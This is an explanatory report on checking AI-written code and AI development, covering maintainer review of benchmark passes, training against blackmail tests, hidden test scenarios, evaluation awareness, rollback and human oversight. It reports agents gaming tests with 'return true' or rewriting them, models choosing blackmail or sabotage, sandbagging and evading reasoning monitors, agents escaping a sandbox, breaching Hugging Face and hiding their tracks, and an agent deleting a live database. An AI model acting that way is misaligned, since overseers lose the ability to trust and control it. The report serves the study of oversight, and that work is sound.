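SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Its automated grader runs tests that the coding agent does not see. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the grader. The maintainers said whether they would merge each change, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

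The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model scored 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its changes.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average across the five models, the success rate was 24 percentage points lower when the maintainers judged the changes than when the grader did. Some of the rejected changes were poorly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem.

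The five models dated from mid-2024 to September 2025, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so "roughly half" should not be taken as an estimate for today's agents. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a change after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could have fixed many of the problems. However, the maintainers ignored the agents' failure to include new tests, which favoured the agents.

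The tests covered only part of what maintainers care about, and that finding still applies. Using review as a standard also calls for caution, because the maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted.

Developers can raise a model's test score by training it on examples that resemble the test. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where an AI agent could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The model took such an option in 22% of cases. They then generated thousands of similar situations and trained the model on responses that declined the unethical option, but the rate fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the responses also explained the ethical reasons for declining, and to about 1% with almost three times as much of this data.

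But this training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The researchers call the training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect and does little to remove it.

Training on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice worked better. This dataset was 28 times smaller than the largest set of test-like examples, but it improved the original test score by the same amount, and the resulting model did best on the broader audit. Someone who saw only the original test would have had no reason to prefer either method.

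Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like situations, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations unlike those in the training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. The two models differ in other ways too, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

### Replacing code review with hidden scenarios

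StrongDM, which makes software for controlling access to computer systems, replaced code review with held-out tests, a method borrowed from machine learning. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a three-person team at the company whose rules forbid people from writing or reviewing code. McCarthy is StrongDM's chief technology officer and a member of the team.

The team began with ordinary tests, but its agents found that they could pass narrow ones by writing "return true", without doing useful work. An agent could also rewrite a test stored alongside the code. So the team turned to scenarios, which describe what a user wants to do from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. An AI model judges the results. The team's main measure, satisfaction, is the share of all simulated runs that would probably satisfy the user.

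To run enough scenarios, the team built working copies of six services its software connects to, including Slack and Google Docs. It can test thousands of scenarios an hour on these copies and cause failures that would be dangerous in the real services. McCarthy justifies this approach by arguing that since late 2024, agents working for long periods have tended to build on correct work, whereas earlier agents accumulated errors. If that is true, people can judge the software by what it does, without reading its code.

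In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) likens the hidden scenarios to an outside testing team, which is expensive but very effective. He visited the team in October 2025 and was impressed by the copied services, but he calls security software the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed AI code. He also questions the cost, since McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer.

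Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the same kind of technology writes the code and tests whether it works, so the testing agents may have the same blind spots as the agents that wrote it. If the software fails, customers may be unable to find anyone responsible for the faulty part. The engineers may also have lost the skills to repair it, because they stopped reading code long before.

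Shared blind spots are a particular worry in access control. A system that let everyone in would satisfy every legitimate user, so "return true" could score highly unless the scenarios included people the system should refuse. A reviewer would spot that line immediately. Hidden scenarios can also become less effective with reuse. If agents keep revising the code until satisfaction rises, the scores gradually reveal what the scenarios reward, as repeated submissions did in Anthropic's April study.

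McCarthy gives no fault rate and no comparison with reviewed code. The account is good evidence that a small team can build working software this way, but it doesn't show how safe the software is.

### When a model recognises a test

An ordinary program generally follows the same instructions whether a tester or a customer is using it, but a model may infer that it is being tested and behave differently. Keeping the test questions secret does not prevent this, because a model can recognise that a situation is artificial even if it has never seen it before.

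OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of being aware it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had two months earlier, according to the extracts on thezvi. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Its scores on most alignment tests were about the same as its predecessor's. The similar scores could mean that the two models behave equally well, or that the newer one behaves worse when it does not suspect a test. Mowshowitz takes the second view because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

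GPT-6 Astra could already deliberately underperform without being detected when testers instructed it to. OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other evaluations, GPT-6 Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. But a model that recognises when it is being evaluated could distort that result too. OpenAI later cautioned that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

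Developers can make a test harder for a model to recognise by building it from real use. In what OpenAI calls deployment simulation, researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model and have the new model respond instead. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The method cannot fully show how people would use a new model, because they may give a more capable model different work.

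### Independent replication

Replicating a software result can be as simple as building the program on another machine and running the tests again. To repeat a change to a frontier model, outsiders would need the company's data, its training code and a great deal of computing power. Even a faithful repeat can produce a slightly different model, because training involves chance. Outsiders therefore usually repeat only the evaluation.

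Sometimes evaluators cannot get a usable result. METR measures the length of a coding task by how long it takes a person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half of the time. Transformer reports that for GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Leaving out those attempts removed data from some of the most informative tasks. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

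Evaluators also disagreed about GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge of biology. Its scores fell slightly on one group of OpenAI's tests, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, suspects that the model realized it was being tested in some cases and held back. The evaluators also used different tests, which could explain the gap. In either case, OpenAI's scores alone would not have revealed the discrepancy.

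### Staged release and rollback

Software teams often give a new version to a few users first, watch for errors and then release it more widely. If something goes wrong, they return to the previous version. The same approach also works for a model's direct effects on users. OpenAI, for example, took about a day to restore the old GPT-4o.

OpenAI has since added stages before release. Frontier models train in sandboxes without live internet access, and they must pass a safety review before employees can use them for practical work. OpenAI also restricted internal use of GPT-6 Astra at first. It says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when more time was needed to meet the company's safety standards.

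Rollback is much less effective once a model has helped to build its successor. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the ethical advice that Kutasov and colleagues used as training data. They chose Sonnet 4 over Claude Opus 4 because Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove. If someone later found a subtle flaw in Sonnet 4's advice, withdrawing Sonnet 4 would not remove the flaw from any model trained on that advice.

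OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card describes a more serious version of this problem. A model could alter evaluation results, produce unsuitable training data or give researchers a misleading account of an experiment. The work might look ordinary and do no immediate harm, but if it passed automated checks and human review, it could weaken the research and safety measures the company relies on for later models.

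Software has a milder version of the same problem. Restoring old code does not bring back customer records that the faulty code overwrote, so careful teams keep backups. An AI company could keep earlier copies of its models and record which model produced each dataset, code change and experimental result. It could then retrain from a point before the faulty contribution. But retraining a large model is expensive, and the records would not show every decision that researchers based on a false result.

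### Review after incidents

After a serious failure, a software team finds the cause and adds a test or safeguard. The team can often trace the failure to a specific line of code.

AI companies can investigate an incident in much the same way, but finding the cause is harder. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had escaped from a secure test and tried to cover their tracks. Besides pausing some training, OpenAI tightened its sandboxes and extended monitoring to all internal use of models with tools. It also told two members of Congress that it was developing automated shutdown. These safeguards limit what a model can do when it misbehaves, regardless of the cause.

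Researchers usually have to find that reason by experiment. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail in tests, and Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally encouraged blackmail, the behaviour might have spread from other training, or the safety training might not have covered this kind of situation. After comparing models trained in different ways, they concluded that the gap in safety training was largely responsible. Most of that training consisted of ordinary chats, while the blackmail tests involved an agent using tools. The researchers still do not fully understand why some of their remedies work.

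An investigation also begins only when somebody notices a problem. An altered experimental result might go unnoticed until several later models depend on it.

### One training change taken through every check

Suppose a company's coding agent sometimes reports that a task is finished without mentioning that a file was missing. OpenAI found a similar tendency in its GPT-6.2 models, but the details here are invented. A research agent proposes adding 5,000 training examples in which the coding agent reports such obstacles.

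| Check | What a machine can settle | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Whether every example has the required format | Which obstacles users need to know about |
| Separate approver | Whether the code runs and the data contains test questions | Whether the examples teach the right lesson |
| Regression tests | Whether any old score fell by more than chance | Whether a loss is acceptable |
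| Held-out tests | The score on hidden tasks | Whether the tasks resemble real work |
| Replication | Whether a second training run gives a similar score | Whether both teams made the same assumption |
| Staged release and rollback | Whether omissions exceed an agreed limit | Who may use the model, and for what |
| Incident review | Which work the model contributed to | What caused the fault and what needs redoing |

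A person first writes the rule that the agent must report any obstacle that affects the finished work, since reporting every obstacle would fill the reports with trivial delays. An AI reviewer from the same model family as the research agent then passes all 5,000 examples because each one is correct. A researcher from another team reads 100 of them and notices that nearly all concern missing files. She allows a small trial but asks for hidden tasks with other kinds of obstacles.

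On tasks like the training examples, the omission rate falls from 20% to 4%, and no regression test shows a clear loss. On 1,000 hidden tasks involving problems such as refused permissions and contradictory instructions, the rate falls only from 18% to 15%, which could be chance, so the researcher rejects the change.

The research agent tries again with more varied obstacles and explanations of why users need to know about them. Because the earlier hidden results guided this revision, the company writes a new hidden set. The omission rate falls from 18% to 6% on the new set, and a second team repeats the training and gets 7%. That team also tries the model on tasks from employees' past work, in case the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

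The company now lets employees use the model for ordinary product work but keeps it out of research for the first month, so it cannot yet help develop its successor. A program compares the model's reports with the logs of what it did, and restores the old model if omissions exceed 10%.

In the third week, the rate reaches 12% and the program switches everyone back within minutes. By then, the team has relied on the new model's reports to merge 40 changes. An engineer can find all 40 in the logs and has to decide which to check again.

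## When human approval becomes nominal

The researcher in that invented example could reject the first training change because she had time, expertise, independent evidence and the authority to refuse with little downside. If she had lacked these, the company would have had the same approval step but might still have used the faulty data.

### What a reviewer needs

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists seven conditions for effective human oversight, with a way to check each one:

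- The reviewer can do the task without the machine. A company can check this by counting how many planted faults the reviewer catches unaided.
- The reviewer has more time than a competent person needs. Review times and the length of the queue show whether this is true.
- The reviewer sees the evidence, where the work came from and how uncertain the machine is. An audit of past decisions shows how often something was missing.
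- The reviewer records a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation. The records also show how often the two disagree.
- The reviewer's work includes some planted faults, to keep them alert. Their catch rate should not fall over time.
- The reviewer does not belong to the team that builds or runs the model. Reporting lines show this.
- Someone can stop the process before it does serious harm. Drills measure how long stopping takes.

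The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but most of its list draws on earlier research. The five cases suggest adding two conditions. People with the power to stop something need to be able to use it without unacceptable consequences, and reviewers need to hear about the faults they missed so they can learn from them.

### The five cases compared

| | Agent's commands | Pull requests | Bun and the Riemann proof | Alignment experiments | Anthropic's next model |
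|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to judge | Seconds, many times a session | Minutes, and less as volume grows | Too little to read either, enough to run checks | Enough for the winning methods | Not published |
| Competence to judge | Low for obscure commands | Good if the reviewer knows the code | Good for Bun; for the proof, good on what it states | Good so far | Good, though staff can lose track of the work |
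| Information at the point of decision | Often one line of code | The whole change, often without its purpose | Old tests for Bun, proof checkers for the proof | Scores, code and logs | Test results and risk reports, partly secret |
| Independence from the author | The user did not write the command | Often only the person who requested the change | Bun's own lead engineer; outsiders for the proof | Researchers at the same company | Mostly the company's own leaders |
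| Power to refuse at a bearable cost | Yes, with one click | Yes, at the price of delay | Yes for both | Yes | Power yes, but at a very high cost |
| Feedback on past mistakes | Almost none | Slow, through later bugs | 19 known regressions for Bun; immediate for the proof | Fast, from withheld tests | Slow, and often only after the fact |

Human approval of permission prompts and of model development is weak for nearly opposite reasons. Someone approving commands can refuse without consequence but has little time and little information. Anthropic's leaders have expertise and formal authority, but the company could lose revenue and its place at the frontier if they refuse. An extra hour per decision would greatly improve the approval of commands but might barely affect the approval of model development.

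The table also shows that reading more of the work does not guarantee better oversight. People read every permission prompt, at least in principle, but caught few of the dangerous ones, whereas they have excellent reasons to accept the Riemann proof despite reading almost none of it.

### Which conditions are necessary

A reviewer needs time only to check what the tools have not verified. For the Riemann proof, that was a short statement and its definitions. If the tools verify nothing, the reviewer needs time to read everything.

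Reviewing larger decisions may also make better use of a person's time. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, although some of those rejections only ask for a small change. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* predicts that when there are many actions, people will catch more faults by setting limits in advance and auditing a sample than by approving each action. Nobody has tested this prediction directly. The paper would allow sampling in place of individual approval mainly for actions that the company can undo.

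The limits also have to be specific, since the people in Yan's study who set rules for broad categories did worse than those who approved each action. Technical limits are safer than instructions. In 2025, for example, a coding agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. The vendor responded by separating development data from live data, improving rollback and adding a planning-only mode.

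Requiring reviewers to be able to do the task unaided seems too strict. Nobody could have written the Riemann proof unaided, and Wen and colleagues spent far less time checking their agents' methods than inventing them would have taken. Reviewers do need to be competent to answer the question they are asked, such as whether a formal statement matches the original problem. Answering it may be much easier or much harder than doing the work.

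Reviewers need information because they can't judge something they have no sign of. OpenAI's launch of a sycophantic GPT-4o showed that even a vague impression that something is wrong counts for little without a measurement to support it.

The process needs an independent check, but the approver need not provide it. Sumner both led the Bun rewrite and merged it, which is a poor arrangement in principle, but most of the protection came from tests that existed before the agents started. Those tests could not show whether the rewrite was a good idea, and an approver with no stake in the project would have been more valuable for deciding that.

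Human approval is always nominal if the approver cannot refuse. It also becomes less meaningful as the downsides of refusing grow, because approvers will want to be more certain before they object.

A reviewer can make a single good decision without feedback, but over months reviewers and their managers need it to tell whether the reviewing has got worse. Reviewers also lose their skill without feedback, a problem that engineers encountered in factories long before AI wrote code.

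### Bainbridge on operators who lose their skill

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) wrote about people who supervise automated factories and aircraft. Designers often regard human operators as unreliable and automate as much of their work as possible. That leaves the operators with the tasks the designers could not automate, including taking over when something goes wrong.

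Operators who only watch lose the skill they need to take over. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Operators also have to take over when the process is already behaving abnormally, which demands more skill than running it normally.

Knowledge fades similarly, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants depended on knowledge their operators had gained under manual control, which the next generation would lack. AI companies may be in this position now. In 2026, Anthropic quoted an employee who had not written any code for about five months. A programmer with years of practice can probably still review code well after such a break, but someone who starts a career by directing agents may never gain the same knowledge.

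Operators also need to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge noted that some arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the plant before taking over. A developer who gets a permission prompt in the middle of other work hasn't had time to prepare like this.

Monitoring is difficult even for skilled people. Bainbridge cited research showing that highly motivated people cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms help, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not ensure that they pay attention, because they can write down numbers without taking them in, and a reviewer can fill in a checklist the same way.

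Bainbridge's most serious objection is that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, a person has no good way to tell when those decisions are wrong. She thought operators could judge only whether the decisions seemed acceptable in general, and called checking them in detail an impossible task.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge suggested that operators of automated plants take control by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. At an AI company, the equivalent would be for staff to code and do research regularly without AI, but the company would lose some of the speed it wanted from the agents.

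Later evidence supports much of this. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that the problems persisted even as technology became faster and more reliable. It relied on published cases, so it could not show how common the problems were. It also described a newer problem in cloud computing, where resources are so cheap that developers can bypass company procedures and end up with less dependable systems.

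The best reply to Bainbridge is that reviewers of code and research often have the time her operators lacked. A reviewer can leave a pull request unmerged for a week and run the code as often as necessary, whereas a pilot cannot pause the aircraft. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. She also recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, so that nobody needs the skill to take over. A software team that can return to the previous version is in much the same position.

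This reply is weaker when the work is urgent. A company racing its rivals puts its reviewers back under time pressure, and returning to an older model does not undo what the newer model contributed to its own successor.

Another reply is that designers are wrong to see human unpredictability only as a weakness. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) responds to Bainbridge by calling variability an indispensable asset, without which few of the usual remedies would work. OpenAI's testers, for example, sensed something wrong with a model that had passed its quantitative tests. Their impressions came from experience with earlier models, so their example is also a reason to keep people in practice.

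### Green on rules that give false comfort

Rules that require human oversight assume that people can provide it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents and found little evidence for that assumption. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, but an agency can avoid this restriction by adding a person who agrees with every decision the machine makes. Fourteen stress the person's freedom to disagree with the machine. The other seven call for "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it precisely.

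Being free to overrule an AI system helps only if people do so when it is wrong. According to the research Green reviews, people often follow bad recommendations and overrule good ones. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended releasing. Explaining the recommendations may not help, since in some experiments explanations made people trust incorrect recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

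Green's larger objection is that a human check can make a poor system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a program that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green points out that such a program has a purpose only if it is allowed to change decisions, in which case it has to be good enough to do so.

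Human checks can also shift blame onto the people who perform them. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. Green argues that those who chose and supplied the system were more responsible. A software company could similarly blame a developer for approving one bad command out of hundreds, even though the company decided to rely on such approvals.

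False comfort can do more harm than the check prevents. The testers in Anthropic's study stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so 86.4% got through. Suppose a company feels safer because a person approves every command, and gives its agents more freedom, so that they attempt 16% more dangerous commands than before:

1.16 × 0.864 ≈ 1.00

As many dangerous commands now get through as would if the company had restricted the agents more tightly and had no approval step. With any larger increase, the approval step would make things worse.

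Much of Green's evidence comes from predictions about people, so it applies only partly to software. Green argues that assessing a prediction is harder than making one. This is plausible for a judge, who can't check the prediction against the outcome until months or years later. But a programmer can run the code today, and Wen and colleagues could test their agents' methods on new data. Green's argument is strongest for the parts of AI research that resemble forecasting, such as predicting whether a model that passed its tests will behave well after release. Wen and colleagues expect their advantage to shrink, because agents that pursue only a high score may produce methods that people find hard to follow.

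Human checks can also improve. Green accepts this and mentions having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends the same practice. In one child-welfare agency, staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

Green proposes institutional oversight in place of "human oversight", a term the article uses only for a person's judgement of an individual decision. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that any human check works, and win public approval. An AI company could similarly measure what share of problems its reviewers catch before relying on them. But an institution's approval can also become nominal, because a board that sees only a summary has the same problem as a user who sees only one line of code.

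### How to tell from outside

Planting faults is the most direct way to test whether reviewers catch them. For AI research, Chan and colleagues propose instructing an AI system to sabotage experiments or manipulate results in a protected copy of a company's systems, then counting how many attempts the company's checks detect. The copy is less realistic than the live systems, and a model told to cheat may behave differently from one that cheats unprompted.

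If reviewers catch 40 out of 50 planted faults, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. Planting more faults would narrow the range, but Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators stop trusting it. A company can reduce this problem by telling reviewers that it plants faults and by removing each one before it can do damage.

Another way to check whether approval is nominal is to compare how often reviewers refuse the machine's output with its known error rate. Some European guidance treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the machine too often. Green argues that frequent disagreement is weak evidence of meaningful oversight, because people may overrule the machine when it is right.

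The refusal rate does set a ceiling, however. Reviewers cannot stop more bad changes than the total number of changes they refuse, so:

largest possible catch rate = share refused ÷ share that is bad

Two hypothetical teams each review 1,000 changes and approve 99% of them. The first team's tests and AI reviewer remove most faults early, so only 12 of the changes that reach a person are bad. The second team has weaker checks, and 60 are bad. We generously assume that all ten changes each team rejects are bad.

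| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bad changes | 12 | 60 |
| Refused, all of them bad | 10 | 10 |
| Approval rate | 99% | 99% |
| Catch rate | 83% | 17% |
| Bad changes approved | 2 | 50 |

The first team's approval rate is sound, but the second team's is too high. Its reviewers refused ten changes, or 1% of the total, when 6% had faults, so they must have approved most of the faulty changes even if all ten refusals were correct.

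An outsider could not tell the teams apart from their approval rates alone, but could do so with an audit. Suppose an auditor picks 200 approved changes at random from each team and finds every fault. The auditor should expect to find about ten bad changes from the second team and probably none from the first. At half an hour per change, each audit would take 100 hours.

Without such an audit, a fall in corrections is hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected or taken over from Claude less and less over the past year, and that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. But another copy of Claude judges the sessions, and it counts one as a success only if the agent clearly did the job without needing corrections. Claude has probably improved a great deal, but if staff also checked less carefully, they would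 make fewer corrections, which could also raise the measured success rate.

Review time is easier to measure. Chan and colleagues suggest using software to record how much of their time researchers spend on activities such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. Kang proposes detecting reviewer fatigue by tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers change something. Short times are more informative than long ones, because nobody can review a thousand lines in ten seconds, while a reviewer with a recorded time of an hour may only have left the window open. Time records also miss thinking away from the screen, and they raise privacy concerns.

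A company can also trace defects back to the review that each piece of work received. Chan and colleagues propose randomly sampling pull requests, experimental analyses and records of how training runs were monitored. For each, the company would note who or what reviewed it, which defects emerged, how serious they were and when they were found. This method comes closest to measuring the oversight gap directly.

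Comparing defect rates across levels of review can mislead if riskier work gets more review. Suppose 5% of carefully reviewed changes later prove defective, compared with 2% of unreviewed changes. Careful review may still be working well, because the company may have used it on the changes most likely to go wrong. The company could test this by randomly assigning similar changes to different levels of review. Research is harder to assess than code because experts may disagree about what counts as a defect, and some mistakes are discovered only years later.

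For high-stakes decisions, such as starting a training run or releasing a model, Chan and colleagues propose adding a short survey to the sign-off. Staff would report whether an AI system suggested the options, wrote the supporting memo or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change, and what human oversight it had. Their answers would show whether the person who formally made the decision had mostly accepted an AI's choice, though staff might understate the AI's role to protect their reputations.

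A company's permission list sets out which actions AI systems may take alone and which need a person's approval or review, but practice may differ from the list. Wu and colleagues found that the freedom developers gave their agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. One developer may therefore closely check an action that another doesn't check at all, so an outsider would need to compare the list with records of what people did.

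Chan and colleagues think companies could start most easily with the decision surveys, time records and permission lists, and that tracing defects would take the most work. Much of this information is commercially sensitive or embarrassing, so they recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. Until then, outsiders will often be unable to tell whether a company's oversight is effective or nominal, since neither its silence nor the presence of an approval step is proof either way.

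### What Article 14 requires

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, overrule it and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

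These rules cover several of the conditions for a real review, including competence, information and the power to refuse. But Article 14 sets no minimum review time or catch rate, and it does not require planted faults. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

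The Act, adopted in 2024, originally set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The binding dates are in the current consolidated text of the Act.

Ordinary coding tools mostly fall outside Article 14 because writing software is not on the list of high-risk uses, which covers areas such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure. Helping to write a credit-scoring system does not make a coding agent high-risk, though the finished system may be. An employer that used a coding tool to evaluate its programmers' performance could come under the rules, because the list includes monitoring and evaluating workers.

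Internal AI research mostly falls outside Article 14 for a different reason. The EU AI Act excludes AI built solely for scientific research, as well as research and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service. A company that gives its own staff an agent to use may have put it into service, but Article 14 would still apply only if the use were high-risk. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce serious risks, but those separate duties do not include Article 14's requirements for human overseers.

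Industry-specific rules can reach further. Kang describes a 2025 Bank of Thailand policy that requires human participation or oversight when banks use AI for functions such as approving credit or opening accounts. Kang argues that when agents write the code for these functions, people also need to oversee how the bank develops it, because the bank remains responsible for the code whoever wrote it. On this view, a person should approve an agent's change to the loan rules even if the law does not class the agent itself as high-risk.
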